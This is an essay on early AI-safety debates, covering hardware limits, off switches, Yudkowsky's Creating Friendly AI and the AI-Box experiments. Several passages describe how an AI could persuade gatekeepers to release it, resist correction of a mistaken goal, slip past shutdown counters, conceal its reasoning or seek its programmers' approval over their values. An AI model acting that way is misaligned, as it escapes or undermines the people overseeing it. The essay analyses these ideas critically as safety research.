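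Rogers would have restricted how much an AI could think, whereas Crocker's box of 1996 restricted only what it could do. Limiting computing power has a considerable advantage, since it should also make an AI worse at finding flaws in its software and at working out what to say to its keepers. The limit is also easier to check than an AI's honesty, because processors can be counted.

It is hard to know where to set a limit on computing power. Leitl supported part of Rogers's case on 3 October when he wrote that below a certain level of hardware, even "provably optimal software" could not go beyond human scale, but he didn't say what the level was. Physics limits what a given computer can do, but people could still allow an AI enough hardware to be dangerous. A seed AI would also keep lowering the safe limit as it improved its own program. Suppose that it becomes dangerous when it runs on 1,000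 computers, and its owners allow it 100. If it then rewrites its program to need only a tenth of the computing power, 100 computers are enough to make it dangerous. The owners would have to set the limit low enough to allow for improvements that they could not have thought of themselves.

Fabulich answered Rogers the same day. He set aside scenarios in which an AI hacks its way out with "an external LED and a ballpoint pen" and argued that an AI markedly smarter than people could persuade them to let it out. He thought it would probably succeed eventually, especially if its arguments against its imprisonment reached the public. He found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up while it constantly begged for a little more access, perhaps just a web browser whose use its keepers could monitor.

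Its owners could prevent this by giving it no means of communicating, but Fabulich wrote that this would turn it into a "giant space heater", and they might as well terminate it.

The first half of this doesn't fully answer Rogers's proposal. Fabulich was talking about an AI already much smarter than its keepers, and Rogers wanted to limit the AI's hardware to keep it from getting that smart. Yudkowsky had conceded in 1999 that a contest with a slightly superhuman AI in a box "might be a fair fight". If a resource limit could hold an AI at that level, persuasion would be much less of a threat. Fabulich could reply that people would ask for the limit to be raised for the same reasons they would ask for the web browser.

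An AI's owner also does not have to choose between letting it talk freely and silencing it. An AI that may only print the factors of a number communicates very little but is still useful. However, the second half of Fabulich's dilemma explains why owners tend to loosen such restrictions. Nobody pays for an AI to keep it quiet, and each increase in access makes it more useful.

His space heater example applies to switching an AI off as well as to keeping it in a box. Nobody would hesitate to switch off an AI that only warmed the room. But as an AI's answers become more valuable, its owners have more reason to give it access to the outside world, and as other people come to rely on those answers, the owners have more reason to leave it running. So a powerful AI is likely to be easy to contain and switch off only if nobody is using it.

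Rogers had another reason to expect pressure on his limits, because he predicted an arms race between governments. In a passage that J. R. Molloy quoted on 3 October, Rogers wrote that each government would expand its AI at "the most voracious pace" it could manage while still theoretically controlling it. He still expected the AIs' intelligence to grow fairly slowly. Molloy replied that a race would give everyone a motive to speed up that growth. It would also give every government a motive to raise its own resource limit before its contingency plans were ready.

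### Fewer dangerous projects

Leitl (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, had questioned on 18 September whether any limit would hold, asking how anyone could predict an AI's growth through many orders of magnitude and guarantee that it would keep to a set of constraints. By 2 October he was saying, as quoted by Yudkowsky, that the logic of the debate had driven him to a position he "formerly wouldn't dream to hold".

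Leitl set out that position in the thread on 3 October. He argued that evolution had made humans too curious for their own good, because a primate that pulls a tail before checking for a tiger at the other end sometimes finds something worth having. The habit used to endanger only the individual, he said, but a few new technologies could spread the results of one person's decision over the whole planet. He had "no silver bullet" and didn't think anyone could contain even most of the danger, but he thought people could reduce the number of "potential apocalyptic nuclei" during the risky period.

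He admitted that the enforcement would be oppressive, nasty and violent, and that it would soon do more harm than good because it would provoke people into rebelling. He hoped that professionals would write rules for themselves, as the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, had begun to do for nanotechnology. He opposed regulating AI while it was still far from being a threat, and thought that people should push the research further as long as it didn't wipe everyone out.

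Reducing the number of projects does help, at least for a while. Suppose that *n* projects each have a chance *p* of causing a disaster in any given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster within *t* years is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^{nt}$$

If *p* is 5%, twenty projects have a 64% chance of causing a disaster in the first year, and four projects have a 19% chance. But if the four continue for five years, their chance also rises to 64%. Leitl's policy would give people more time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

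Yudkowsky replied by asking Leitl what he would consider a "win". He asked how people would get past the tight spot if nanotechnology, AI and uploading were all illegal, and where they would be afterwards. This exaggerated Leitl's proposal, since Leitl had just argued that AI should not be regulated yet. The question is still a good one, because somebody who slows every dangerous project needs either a way to make one of them safe or a reason to expect the danger to pass. Rogers at least had an answer, which was to have people living far from Earth before anyone took the last step.

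Finney questioned whether the danger was large enough to justify such measures. In a list that Samantha Atkins quoted on 2 October, he pointed out that for Leitl's fear to come true, an evolved AI would have to work at all, avoid getting stuck as it improved itself, want to wipe out humans, and succeed. He added that human extinction would also have to be a bad thing. If each of the first four conditions has an 80% chance of being met, given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is still 41%. Clemmensen had also argued in 1996 that an AI might not need to want people dead, if it merely wanted the resources that kept them alive.

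### Could anyone police AI research?

Brian Atkins, by now a director of the Singularity Institute, thought the whole discussion was unrealistic. He told Rogers on 2 October that he didn't expect people to move into space in the next twenty years, and that there would probably be no "Turing Police" in that time to track down all the AIs that hackers and scientists would dream up. The name comes from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, in which such a force stops AIs from becoming too intelligent. Rogers answered that he opposed Turing police, and even regulation, both on principle and because they would be fruitless.

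Finney was less sure that they would never exist. He expected progress to be slow, because computer speeds might level off, software improved slowly, and AI researchers had always been too optimistic. He also argued that an AI could not improve itself rapidly until people had built a superhuman one themselves, since human-level intelligence had so far failed to solve the problem. In the meantime companies would put each improved AI to work, and the public would see what was coming. If people became more worried than hopeful, they might well have the research policed. This was only a forecast, and in March Finney had attacked the surveillance that Joy's plan would need.

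Brian Atkins replied that governments were extremely unlikely to outlaw this kind of software once there was a huge market for it. They would have to allow research that led to useful products and forbid research that led to general intelligence. He asked whether officials would watch every line of code that every hacker on the planet typed, when strong encryption would let people hide it.

Finney expected commercial success to warn people of the danger, while Atkins expected it to make them unwilling to stop. Both could be right, in which case the public would understand the danger best when a ban had become most expensive. Atkins was using a form of the dependence argument, but applying it to legislation rather than to an off switch.

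His point about code is less convincing. Leitl replied that intelligence was "not only a software problem", because capable AI also needed powerful hardware. An inspector could look for large computers without reading anybody's programs. Leitl saw two problems with this. He asked how much hardware an average hacker would own by 2020, and he thought the internet as a whole already had enough computing power, so people would have to secure it against self-spreading programs.

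### Thousands of small steps

Samantha Atkins wanted gradual change, without police or a sudden launch. In September she had suggested augmenting humans bit by bit, first with external hardware and then with implants. Leitl objected, in a message she quoted on 27 September, that this would be slow, technically demanding and medically risky. On 5 October Atkins proposed bringing more and more AI into people's work in "many thousands of small steps". People should take each step only after the earlier ones had proved safe enough and beneficial to everyone. Society would also have to look after those who lost their jobs to machines.

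In another post that morning she argued that AI would become more general and self-aware over time, and that it was far less likely to be deadly if people built up trust and a symbiotic relationship with it along the way. She thought building a superintelligence in a basement and springing it on the world "one fine morning" would produce the most fear and the greatest chance of a bad outcome. She also thought a ban was very unlikely because the limited AI of 2000 was already "quite crucial" wherever people used it.

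Her plan gives people many chances to notice a mistake while it is still small, which neither Yudkowsky's plan nor the basement launch does. It also matches, step for step, the process Kaczynski described, in which people adopt each machine because it brings better results and then come to need it. Her tests would catch a machine that did harm early on, but not one that worked well for years, became essential, and then went wrong.

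As a third test, she could have asked whether people can still undo the step. A hospital that lets an AI schedule its operations could schedule them by hand one day a month, and postpone the next step if its staff could no longer do so. The exercise would cost money and somewhat reduce efficiency, so a hospital that skipped it would look better in the short run. Gradual adoption can therefore preserve the off switch only if somebody keeps funding such exercises.

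### An off switch "not currently in the plans"

The Singularity Institute's view of off switches came out of a joking exchange on 5 November 2000, when members were teasing Brian Atkins about the institute's official car, a BMW that he said was for quick getaways. Spike Jones asked where anyone would run to if the project succeeded. Atkins joked about a bunker and a small arsenal.

Jones then made what he called a semi-serious point, which another member quoted the next day. He said that whenever Drexler or the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle spoke in public, they mentioned safeguards, such as Merkle's "broadcast architecture". In that design, tiny machines act only on instructions transmitted to them, so people can stop them by ending the transmission. Jones asked what the institute's equivalent was, and whether any technology would let it "hit the off switch if something goes awry".

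Brian Atkins answered on 6 November that he thought about safety every day. The project was still at a conceptual stage, he wrote, and the institute planned to make progress on safety as it went along, beginning with a conceptual paper. An off switch was "not currently in the plans", though one might become more possible later. The main aim was to reduce all possible risks before anyone hit the "on switch". He compared this to the Foresight Institute's hope of reducing the risks of nanotechnology before the public had access to it. He thought his own institute was in a better position, because it had "perfect control over the initial conditions" and could run simulations to see how things might progress.

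Leitl had pointed out in September that controlling an AI's starting point is of little use without a way to predict how it will develop. Simulation may not provide one, because researchers would have to simulate a thousand improvements to find out what a self-improving AI will do after the thousandth. A simulation detailed enough to get them all right would be the AI itself, already running. A simplified version would be safer but might leave out whatever goes wrong.

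Even if Atkins was right about preparation, that isn't a reason to do without a switch. If careful design left a 10% chance of disaster, and an off switch worked in only one disaster out of five, the switch would still reduce the chance to 8%. It might do harm if it made the designers careless or led the AI to see its makers as a threat, but Atkins didn't make either argument. He did mention a competing project, due for completion by about 2003, that the institute thought had some chance of "waking up", and people who fear a rival can come to see any precaution as a delay.

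Samantha Atkins knew of no way to be really safe around a superintelligence, and wondered whether Jones would start it up in space with plenty of weapons pointed at it. In *AI safeguards*, More (2000) said he already planned to discuss the feasibility of safeguards at an Extropy Institute retreat early in 2001. Yudkowsky told Jones that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about the issue, mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. He was now writing about what he called Friendly AI, and the text grew into *Creating Friendly AI* the following year.

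Jones was delighted. He compared AI researchers to the physicists who studied nuclear fission in the 1930s, and thought that safety belonged in discussions of both subjects. The comparison supports his original question, since the physicists who started the first reactor in 1942 had control rods that could stop it.

He had not quite given up on the switch either, and asked for an escape mechanism more convincing than the automatic cutter on the power cable of HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's novels. Adrian Tymes replied late on 6 November, "Escape from what?" Ten years earlier few people had used the internet, he wrote, and now so many powerful people depended on it that nobody could destroy it for long. If someone damaged it, others would repair it because they refused to give up what it gave them. If AIs improved people's lives in a similar way, he argued, the only lasting escape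 would be to go forward until there was nothing left to escape from.

This is the dependence argument again, but it didn't worry Tymes. He expected humans to stay in control, and thought that the first AIs would be slaves without enough physical resources to "checkmate all of humanity". Kaczynski wrote as if people would decide together whether to turn the machines off, but Tymes saw that those who wanted to would have to overcome everyone who didn't. An AI with millions of satisfied users would therefore not need to defend its own power supply.

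Tymes compared going forward to improving cars. He wrote that people in a car culture can't easily give up cars, but they can build cleaner ones. That works because engineers understand what is wrong with an exhaust and can change it while people keep driving. In Kaczynski's third step, however, the system has become too complex for people to make its decisions intelligently, so they would need the machines' help to find out what was wrong with them.

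## 2001 to 2004: building an AI that accepts correction

In November 2000, Spike Jones asked how the Singularity Institute would switch off an AI that went wrong. The institute published a long answer in June 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argued that designers should worry less about restraining an AI and more about giving it goals that would lead it to welcome correction. He called an AI "Friendly" if it acted to benefit people and not to harm them, and he wanted it to stay Friendly after improving itself far beyond human intelligence.

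He did not want designers to rely on an off switch. A cautious forecaster may assume that "someone can always pull the plug on the first version", he wrote, but a cautious designer should assume that the first version has to be right. He compared this to planning a toll bridge. A cautious person forecasting revenue assumes half the expected number of drivers, while a cautious engineer plans for ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. In the same way, the designer of an AI should plan for one that becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, has its own nanotechnology and can hide its thoughts. Goals that stay good under those conditions should also be safe in a weaker machine.

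### Why not treat the AI as an enemy?

Yudkowsky thought Hollywood had taught people to worry about the wrong things, so that they imagined an AI as a resentful prisoner and piled up safeguards to stop it from rebelling. He called this the "adversarial attitude". "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote, arguing that most such safeguards would matter only long after something had gone wrong.

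He also expected the safeguards to multiply. An AI that can rewrite its own program will remove a rule that it regards as a mistake. The programmers must then add a safeguard to protect the rule, and another whenever the AI finds a new way of thinking about it, until every gain in the AI's intelligence looks like a threat. He had argued similarly against Crocker's moral codes in 1996, but had expected the AI to resent them. By 2001 he thought traits like resentment were products of human evolution and would not appear in a program by accident.

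He still wanted safeguards, as long as the AI agreed with them. He argued that a new AI has good reason to doubt itself, just as it would doubt another untested AI of similar design. Radiation could flip a bit in its memory and turn it into something it would now consider dangerous. A Friendly AI should therefore help its programmers build a log that records its thoughts in readable form, in storage it cannot alter. If a later version decided to deceive them, the log would record the decision before the AI could act on it. The log works as a safeguard only if the decision shows up in it and somebody recognises it.

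He paired the log with a rule that the AI should never hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. An AI might one day have a good reason to break the rule, for example if the programmers were about to damage its goals by mistake. But if today's AI knows only that a future version of itself wants to hide something, a malfunction is the more likely explanation, and a malfunction would also do more harm than the programmers' mistake. Today's AI should therefore help to prevent all concealment, even when it would be justified. The argument works for an AI that starts out Friendly and may later go wrong, but it doesn't apply to an AI whose goals were bad from the beginning.

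### A mistaken goal

Yudkowsky distinguished a *supergoal*, which an AI pursues for its own sake, from a *subgoal*, which it pursues because it expects it to serve a supergoal. An AI drops a subgoal that turns out not to help, but it has no similar reason to drop a supergoal. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer wants to delete one of an AI's three supergoals, and the AI refuses because it judges the change by all three, including the one to be deleted. Bostrom had used this reasoning in 1999 to argue that good values would last, but it applies equally to bad values.

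Yudkowsky's remedy was to make Friendliness, whatever that turns out to be, the AI's supergoal, and to have the AI treat the description in its memory as its best guess so far. He called this "external reference semantics" because the goal refers to something outside the AI's description of it, just as "the sky" still refers to the sky when somebody gets its colour wrong.

An invented case shows the difference. An AI runs a town's reservoir. Its programmers wanted people to have enough water, but they gave it the goal of keeping the reservoir full. During a drought, the AI cuts off water to the houses, and a programmer tries to change the goal.

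If the AI treats the goal as final, it compares a future in which the reservoir stays 90% full with one in which the programmer succeeds and the level falls to 40%. It prefers the first, so it resists. It may understand that the programmer meant something else, but nothing in its goal makes that matter. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, an AI replies "So what?" when a programmer tells it that it has misunderstood the word "love".

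If the AI treats the goal as an estimate, it might start out 90% confident that a full reservoir is what the programmers wanted. Yudkowsky gave illustrative figures for a case like this. If the AI is wrong, there is a 90% chance that a programmer will say so. If it is right, there is only one chance in 10,000 that a programmer will mistakenly call it wrong. When the programmer objects, the AI calculates

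$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.999$$

The AI's estimate of the probability that the goal is mistaken rises from 10% to 99.9%. Accepting the change is now the best way to achieve what it wanted all along, so it turns the water back on.

This AI also has a reason to stay in contact with its programmers before any disagreement arises. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Yudkowsky argued that further information could help with the remaining 19%, so the AI would lose something by cutting itself off from the programmers, even if it had no idea what they would tell it.

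### What the AI has to believe about its programmers

The result for the reservoir depends heavily on the figure of one in 10,000, which is how often the AI expects its programmers to object to a correct goal. Only that figure changes in the table.

| Chance of an objection if the goal is right | AI's estimate, after an objection, that the goal is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% |
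| 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% |

At 90% the objection gives the AI no information, because it would have expected one anyway. At 30% it still thinks the goal is probably right, and it will favor keeping the houses cut off unless being wrong would do unusually great harm. So an AI can treat its goals as estimates and still resist correction if it has a low opinion of its programmers' judgment.

For the design to work, the AI must believe that its programmers know more about Friendliness than it does, and that what they type usually reflects that knowledge. At first it holds these beliefs because the programmers typed them in. Yudkowsky admitted this was circular but thought the AI could test the beliefs. If the programmers say that each of 100 statements is 95% certain, about 95 should turn out to be true. He warned programmers never to exaggerate their certainty, because if one in five of their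 "99% certain" statements proved false, the AI would learn to read "99%" as 80%.

The test works well for statements about the physical world, such as "lightning causes thunder." It is much less useful for statements about how to treat people, because the AI's main evidence there is what people tell it. Programmers could be right about everything the AI can check and still have bad values.

The AI might also come to want the programmers' approval instead of what they approve of. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the AI decides that its real goal is to satisfy its programmer and offers to rewire his brain. Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to the goals would not be enough to prevent this, since the AI might try to cause whatever events changed the probabilities. He wanted the AI to consider the reasons behind the programmers' words, and to treat even the structure of its own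 goal system as the work of people who make mistakes. He called his conclusions about this "very tentative".

Yudkowsky also meant correction by programmers to be temporary. He described a "Bayesian Boundary", beyond which an AI understands people so well that it can predict everything its programmers might say, so hearing them say it adds nothing. He expected a Friendly AI to act on whatever they would have told it for good reasons. But the AI would decide which reasons were good, and if it decided wrongly, a protest from the programmers would change nothing because the AI would already have predicted it.

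### Slowing down and shutting down

Yudkowsky did see a use for shutdown in young AIs, which may be too simple to understand why they should slow down. He proposed that any program that improves itself should have a counter to track its improvements. If the program usually made 1,000 improvements a day, 50,000 within 24 hours would trigger an alarm that paged the programmers, saved the program and shut it down. He said the program should check the counter after every improvement, because a lot can happen in an hour.

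In a more general version, the programmers regularly check that the AI still looks all right, and the counter includes only the improvements made since their last check. He also thought that an immediate shutdown was too extreme, "verging on the adversarial". He preferred that the AI stop improving itself at 50,000 and call the programmers, and shut down only if the count reached 51,000.

An AI that accelerated steadily could improve a great deal before the alarm went off. If it began at 1,000 improvements a day and doubled its rate daily, it would make 62,000 improvements over the next five days but never 50,000 in a single day. Programmers who confirmed every evening that all was well would get no earlier warning from the second version. Yudkowsky recognised that the counter would also miss a small number of very good improvements, and he called it a makeshift. Still, it would take almost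 no effort to add, and he recommended it for every self-improving program.

A more mature AI would notice that something had shut it down for eight hours, and might not tolerate it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted it to understand that it should stop because too much improvement without outside guidance might make it unFriendly. For AIs at an intermediate stage, he combined the two methods. The AI's own goals would include stopping improvement at 50,000 and shutting down at 51,000, and separate code would shut it down at 51,050 if it had done neither. The programmers could keep this code secret, provided that an AI that discovered it would agree it had been a reasonable precaution. The institute was now recommending an off switch, at least for AIs not yet clever enough to find it, seven months after Brian Atkins had said that one was "not currently in the plans".

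Yudkowsky wrote that an unFriendly superhuman AI "probably counts as a total loss for humanity" even if it is isolated in a locked basement with no internet access and only a text terminal. He asked readers to take this as given and did not argue for it in that text.

He also expected even a Friendly AI to limit how long people could hold it back. It would postpone its final leap in intelligence while the programmers caught up, and they could ask for more time, but the AI would decide when they had had enough. He thought that probably no sensible goal system could justify a permanent delay, or a series of delays that the AI attributed to "loss of nerve".

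### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Little of this would have been necessary if superintelligence were bound to be benevolent. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. The AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". That December, Yudkowsky told Kate Riley that he would give up his life if a Power decided against humanity. He later marked much of the plan as obsolete, citing a private research team and a better understanding of seed AI, but no new doubt about what the AI would decide.

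Yudkowsky's first clear sign of doubt came in November 2000, when he admitted to Jones that he had simply assumed morality was objective. By June 2001 he was treating a hostile or indifferent superintelligence as a real possibility. *Creating Friendly AI* includes a scenario much like Clemmensen's of 1996, in which an AI turns the solar system into computers, this time to prove a mathematical conjecture. Yudkowsky no longer relied on objective morality to prevent this, though he added, "I'll take that if I can get it". But he kept much of his old optimism. He hoped that any competent team would end up with essentially the same Friendly AI, because the AI would correct the team's mistakes, and he saw no good reason why such an AI should not race to superintelligence and gain as much physical power as it could.

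On 29 December 2004, in a reply to Justin Corwin on SL4, Yudkowsky called his earlier belief in inevitable benevolence a mistake and explained how he thought he had made it. When he was young, his parents and others kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and that arguing against it had prepared him to make the opposite error about AIs. He was recalling this years later, but his account fits his posts of 1996, in which a sufficiently intelligent mind discovers what it ought to do.

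The same message shows a second change. In 2001 he had wanted an AI that could recover from its programmers' errors, and he thought a nearly skeletal design might conceivably fill itself in. By 2004 he wanted to use only algorithms whose workings he understood, within a complete theory, and said he yearned for the days when he thought he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". He now thought a Friendly AI was harder to build than one that merely improved itself, and he expected a carelessly built one to turn the solar system into paperclips.

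### Hibbard and the smiley faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, agreed with Yudkowsky that it was better to design an AI's motives than to constrain it with rules. In 2001 he had proposed using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever it is rewarded for. His AI would be rewarded for making people happy, and would judge their happiness from faces, voices and body language. He wrote a critique of the institute's guidelines on Friendly AI in May 2003, and he and Yudkowsky were still arguing on SL4 in June 2006.

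Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard found this inconsistent, since the AI would be clever enough to take over the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could easily tell them apart, but might still put them in the same category. He compared it to an army program that was supposed to learn to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs but learned to recognise cloudy days instead. He argued that even a program the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if it had learned from the same photographs.

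By 2004 Hibbard had revised his design so that the AI would keep learning, with human agreement as its reward for classifying things correctly. People could then correct it when it confused a smiley face with a smile. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI might prefer tiny loudspeakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard was confident that a superintelligence would learn what people mean by "human", and he was probably right, but the reservoir AI also knew what its programmer meant. Hibbard needed a reward that would make the AI care about people's agreement and not just the signal of it. Yudkowsky had faced the same problem in 2001 with the AI that offered to rewire its programmer's brain.

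Hibbard also doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, and thought "more likely" was about the best anyone could claim. If so, people need some control to fall back on when the design fails, and he looked for it in politics. In November 2005 he called for "collective, democratic control" over the technology in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a web page that lists his writings. The following May he wanted the Singularity Summit to include an advocate of regulating AI without banning it. Yudkowsky had marked regulation with a minus sign in his book's list of policies.

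### Goertzel and the wrong master

Ben Goertzel, whose company was building an AI called Webmind, called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in many years. On 1 October 2000, before it came out, he had written on SL4 that he was not greatly concerned about an AI turning evil by itself, since it would grow up serving people rather than fighting off predators. He was more worried about "evil humans using AI in evil ways".

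This is a problem for any AI that accepts correction, because a thief or a dictator can also correct it. Yudkowsky's design partly addresses the problem by having the AI treat what people tell it as evidence, not as orders. In one of his examples, the AI learns that fulfilling a request from Saddam Hussein would lead to something unFriendly. But a young AI defers to its programmers because it knows so little about Friendliness, which makes it easy to misuse.

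In December 2004 Yudkowsky replied differently, saying that an AI built for a single purpose would have no switch that thieves could flip to give it a different purpose, although they might still blow up the world. That makes theft of the AI less dangerous, but if the programmers chose the wrong purpose, they would find it just as hard to change.

Goertzel also feared that in a community of compassionate AIs, a single selfish one could make itself king. A central authority could not keep selfish AIs out, because nobody owned the internet. He suggested that the other AIs refuse to deal with them, but expected selfish AIs to learn to hide their selfishness. Yudkowsky likewise thought that if enough people built AIs, one would eventually be an aggressor. He still proposed a Sysop to keep the peace, which again raises den Otter's question of who would monitor it.

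### What restraint could have added

The comparison with the toll bridge is a good reason to design an AI's goals as if nobody could switch it off, but the switch still matters, just as a bridge built for heavy trucks still needs rails along its sides. Most of the safeguards in *Creating Friendly AI* need the AI's agreement, so an error that spoils its goals will probably spoil the safeguards as well. External restraints can fail too, but not necessarily for the same reason.

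Rules for shutting down, inspecting and restarting an AI would have been most useful for AIs of roughly human ability, which Bostrom thought people could confine and monitor. Anyone who expects AI to pass through that stage within hours has little reason to study it. If the stage lasts for years, people need to know who can order a shutdown, what to look for in the saved program and what would justify starting it again. They would face these questions every time Yudkowsky's counter went off. He noted that people would have "an awful lot" to do, without the AI's help, before they could safely wake it, but he was much more interested in AIs that would stay awake and cooperate.

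He did consider one tool that would have helped, a "flight recorder" that would store every input to the AI. Investigators could then reconstruct any moment of the AI's history and examine it with software the AI had never touched. Unlike the cooperative log, the recorder would not depend on the AI to report its own thoughts. He thought only very well-funded projects could afford one, and that it would reduce anxiety far more than risk.

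The design that replaced restraint did not last, which made the turn away from restraint a greater loss. In June 2006 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a section that rederived a standard result about the value of information. He stood by some of his criticisms of other people's methods, noting that "it is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right".

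## The AI-Box experiments, from 2002

In June 2001 Yudkowsky asked readers of *Creating Friendly AI* to accept without argument that an unFriendly superintelligence would probably mean disaster even if it were locked in a basement with only a text terminal. Nine months later he tried to demonstrate one way this could happen. He played an AI in a box, somebody else played its gatekeeper, and they exchanged messages in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper refused to release the AI, Yudkowsky paid him a small sum.

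In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced the first two games to the Extropians list on 6 July. He introduced them with an imaginary conversation. One speaker wants to keep an AI in sealed hardware until it convinces its programmers that it is safe, much as Crocker had proposed in 1996. The second replies that an AI cleverer than humans would talk them into releasing it. The first speaker can't see how, because "I can always just say no", so they agree to try it for $10.

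The next day a member named Michael Wiik called the idea ridiculous and asked what such an experiment would prove. Yudkowsky answered that people kept telling him they couldn't imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to persuade them against their will, and he wanted to show they were wrong. This was a narrower claim than the one he had made to Crocker, that the right words would work "more or less inevitably".

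### The rules

The players in the first two games agreed on only two things in advance, secrecy and the minimum length. Yudkowsky wrote a full set of rules after the second game, and said that he had voluntarily kept to the AI's half of them in both. The main ones are:

- The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer the other player anything real, such as money.
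- The gatekeeper must knowingly choose to release the AI. It doesn't count if the AI tricks him into typing the words, or gets him to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking to the AI for the agreed time, and can't destroy it before then.
- He may resist however he likes, including by bad logic, dropping out of character or simply refusing to be convinced.
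- The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one. If he inspects the AI's program, the AI player tells him what he finds.
- There is only one gatekeeper. He has sole power to release the AI, and the final word in any dispute about the rules.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the result, unless both agree.

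Wiik had asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied, perhaps even about accepting the rules. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper announces that he let the AI out. An AI player who cheated would still need the gatekeeper's consent, and getting it would "show something in itself".

Some of the rules make the game harder for the AI than a real escape would be. Brown had warned in 1998 that anything a company took out of its AI's vault could be a trap. A real AI could escape through such a trap without anyone deciding to release it, but that wouldn't count in the game.

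Other rules favour the AI. For two hours, the gatekeeper can't switch it off, or even arrange to destroy it if it argues for its freedom, although a real project could adopt that policy. He also can't check anything independently. Even if the AI offered a proof of its honesty, the AI player would announce whether the proof was valid. The gatekeeper can ignore the announcement, so he can still win, but he can't use the evidence that would best distinguish an honest AI from a liar.

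If the gatekeeper player asks for a week to think, the AI player may declare that the week has passed and carry on talking. A real gatekeeper could spend that week away from the terminal, discussing the AI's arguments with other people.

### Three wins and two losses

Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in the first game. David McFadzean, who had managed the Extropians list in the 1990s, was the gatekeeper in the second. Both let Yudkowsky out. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* dates their messages about the results to 8 March and 5 July 2002.

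By October 2008 Yudkowsky had disclosed three more games. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he accepted some of the offers after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he "didn't like the person I turned into" when he started to lose. A web page with nearly the same title as the wiki article, *AI-Box Experiment*, places these games in 2004 and 2005, but it cites no dated record.

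| Date | Gatekeeper | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 | Released after about four hours |
| Between July 2002 and October 2008 | A volunteer | Larger | Released |
| Between July 2002 and October 2008 | Russell Wallace and another volunteer, in separate games | Larger | Not released in either game |

McFadzean did not give in within the two hours. On 8 July Yudkowsky explained that two hours was the minimum time a gatekeeper had to listen, and that the AI could continue for as long as the gatekeeper was willing to stay. McFadzean could therefore have left halfway through and collected his $20. Yudkowsky had to persuade him to keep listening before he could persuade him to open the box. A project that limited its staff to two hours with the AI might have stopped him, but it would also have to stop them from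 coming back the next day.

One release is enough to refute a gatekeeper who says that nobody could persuade him. It says little about how often a skilled player would succeed. If Yudkowsky had the same chance *p* of winning each game, independently of the others, his chance of exactly *k* wins in five games would be

$$P(k) = \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

The usual 95% interval for his success rate runs from roughly 15%, at which he would have only a 2.5% chance of winning three or more of the five games, to roughly 95%, at which he would have only a 2.5% chance of winning three or fewer. This interval is only approximate, because it assumes that he had decided in advance to play five games, whereas he stopped after two losses.

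Five games are too few to show that larger stakes made him more likely to lose. He won both small-stakes games and one of the three larger-stakes games. Three wins can be distributed among five games in ten ways, and three of those include both small-stakes games. Given three wins in total, he would therefore have had a 30% chance of winning both even if the money made no difference. For the three larger-stakes games alone, the 95% interval for his chance of winning runs from about 1% to 91%.

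The players' own accounts provide some better evidence about stakes. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win, such as money or status. Wallace, who won, said that he had taken the question of release seriously but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it". Yudkowsky recalled that the people offering large sums had seemed merely curious, rather than sincerely convinced that even a superhuman AI would fail to persuade them, but that the money had tempted him.

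Both the stakes and the kind of gatekeeper changed between the second game and the third, so the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the players' beliefs. In 2002 Yudkowsky would play only against people who wanted to box superhuman AIs and who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Those were the right opponents for refuting the claim, but they may be unusually easy to beat, because somebody who can't imagine a good argument for opening the box hasn't prepared an answer to one.

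### The secret transcripts

On 9 July Yudkowsky told Zero Powers, who wanted to read the conversations, that they would stay secret. He didn't want people to look through a transcript and say it wouldn't have convinced them. He thought supporters of boxing would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper. He also said he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", comparing his method to the login that gives complete control of a computer.

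His main reason has some force. A persuasive argument is often fitted to one person's beliefs and weaknesses, so a reader who finds it unconvincing learns only that it wouldn't work on him, and an AI talking to him would try something else. The secrecy rule also protected the players from embarrassment, so they could try things they would never do in public.

But secrecy also keeps people from knowing whether a real AI could use the winning argument. Suppose Yudkowsky had told the gatekeepers to let him out because a win for the AI would make people take the danger of AI more seriously. The wiki article lists this among the arguments an AI player might use. A gatekeeper could find it convincing because he knew he was playing a game with nothing dangerous in the box. A real AI couldn't use it, because its release would be the disaster that people needed to be warned about.

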